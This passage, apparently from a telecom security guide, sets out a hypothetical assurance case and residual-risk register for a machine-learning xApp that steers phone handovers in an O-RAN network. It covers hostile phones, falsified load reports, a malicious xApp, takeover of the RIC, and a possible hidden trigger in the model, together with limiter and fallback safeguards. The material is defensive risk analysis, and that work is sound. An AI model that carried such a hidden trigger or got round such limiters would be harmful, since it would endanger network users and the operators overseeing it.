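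The operator can now complete the assurance case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that such cases may cover only some of the risks, so the operator should state what this one leaves out. The case does not cover jamming or an attacker who controls both the RIC and the base stations. The results below are hypothetical. The last claim is new because the original five concerned only attackers.

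| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile phones cause no more than 10 others to move in a minute | The model reacts only weakly to a few phones | Two-week search for harmful behaviour | Holds for the attacks tried; the worst moved 7 |
| A base-station unit that falsifies its reports gains no more than 20 percent more phones | The limiter compares the O-DU's load figure with the O-CU's count of connected phones | Emulator runs with false load figures | Holds; the gain was 14 percent, or 90 percent without the comparison |
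| The xApp moves no more than 50 phones in a minute, and none into a cell over 80 percent full | Every command passes through the limiter | Replay of hostile commands; live settings | First part holds; second part fails if both load sources are false |
| The xApp reads only its own phones' measurements and sends none out of the RIC | Subscription and network rules block everything else | Log of refused requests from a test application | Holds unless someone takes over the RIC |
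| No employee can change the xApp, its limits or its permissions alone | Each change needs two approvals | Attempts with every type of administrator account | Fails; a cloud administrator replaced the limiter alone |
| If the model decides badly, no cell goes above 95 percent load | The fallback takes over and moves phones out of the fullest cells | A busy evening under the fallback; simulated overloads | Holds if load rises by no more than 2 points a second |

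The limiter and the fallback both run on the RIC, so the third and sixth claims would fail together if an attacker took over the RIC. The assurance case has to record this shared dependency because it is not visible in either claim.

### The residual-risk register and the decision

The register lists the risks that the assurance case could not rule out and names a person responsible for each. *Threat Modeling for O-RAN Cyber Risk, Governance, and Accountability* warns that responsibilities can become unclear when several vendors supply one network, and provides a chart that distinguishes who does the work from who is accountable for it. Another model is the *Open RAN Security Report* from the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), which treats assigning mitigation owners as a separate step in risk analysis.

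| Remaining risk | Rating before and after safeguards | Owner | Review trigger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find a better way to use 20 phones | High; medium | Security test manager | New model or newly published attack | Admit |
| A malicious xApp fills a cell whose O-DU and O-CU both understate its load | High; medium | Radio operations manager | Rise in dropped calls at a low reported load | Restrict: at most 20 phones into any cell in ten minutes |
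| An attacker takes over the RIC | High; high | RIC platform manager | New RIC version or known flaw | Restrict: the hospital's cell refuses handover commands from the RIC |
| The model contains a hidden trigger | High; medium | Supplier manager | Any new model | Restrict: tested version only |
| The model ignores differences in cell capacity | Medium; low | Radio planning manager | Change of spectrum or equipment | Restrict: no moves into cell B before a new test |
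| Measurements reveal where customers go | High; low | Data protection officer | Request for another measurement | Admit |
| A cloud administrator replaces the limiter | High; high | Cloud platform manager | Repair of the approval system | Refuse until a repeat test succeeds |

The new limit of 20 phones in ten minutes is one way to weaken a common cause of failure. Suppose a cell is 79 percent full but reports 50 percent, and each phone adds half a percentage point. A malicious xApp must move 42 more phones into the cell to fill it. This takes 42 seconds at one phone a second, but at least 20 minutes under the new limit, so the monitor that tracks phones' service has time to react. The limiter counts the moves it has approved itself, so a false load report can't affect its count. An attacker who controls the RIC could still remove the limit.

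The operator follows the strictest entry, because a low privacy risk does not compensate for a limiter that one person can replace. It therefore refuses the xApp for now. Once the approval system passes its repeat test, the operator will admit the tested version for 90 days under the four restrictions. The contract covers only that version because the supplier has not yet explained how it will treat retrained models under the Cyber Resilience Act.

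When a review trigger occurs, the entry's owner has seven days to confirm or change the decision. If the owner does neither, the RIC blocks the xApp's commands, and the base stations' own rules control handovers until someone confirms or changes the decision.
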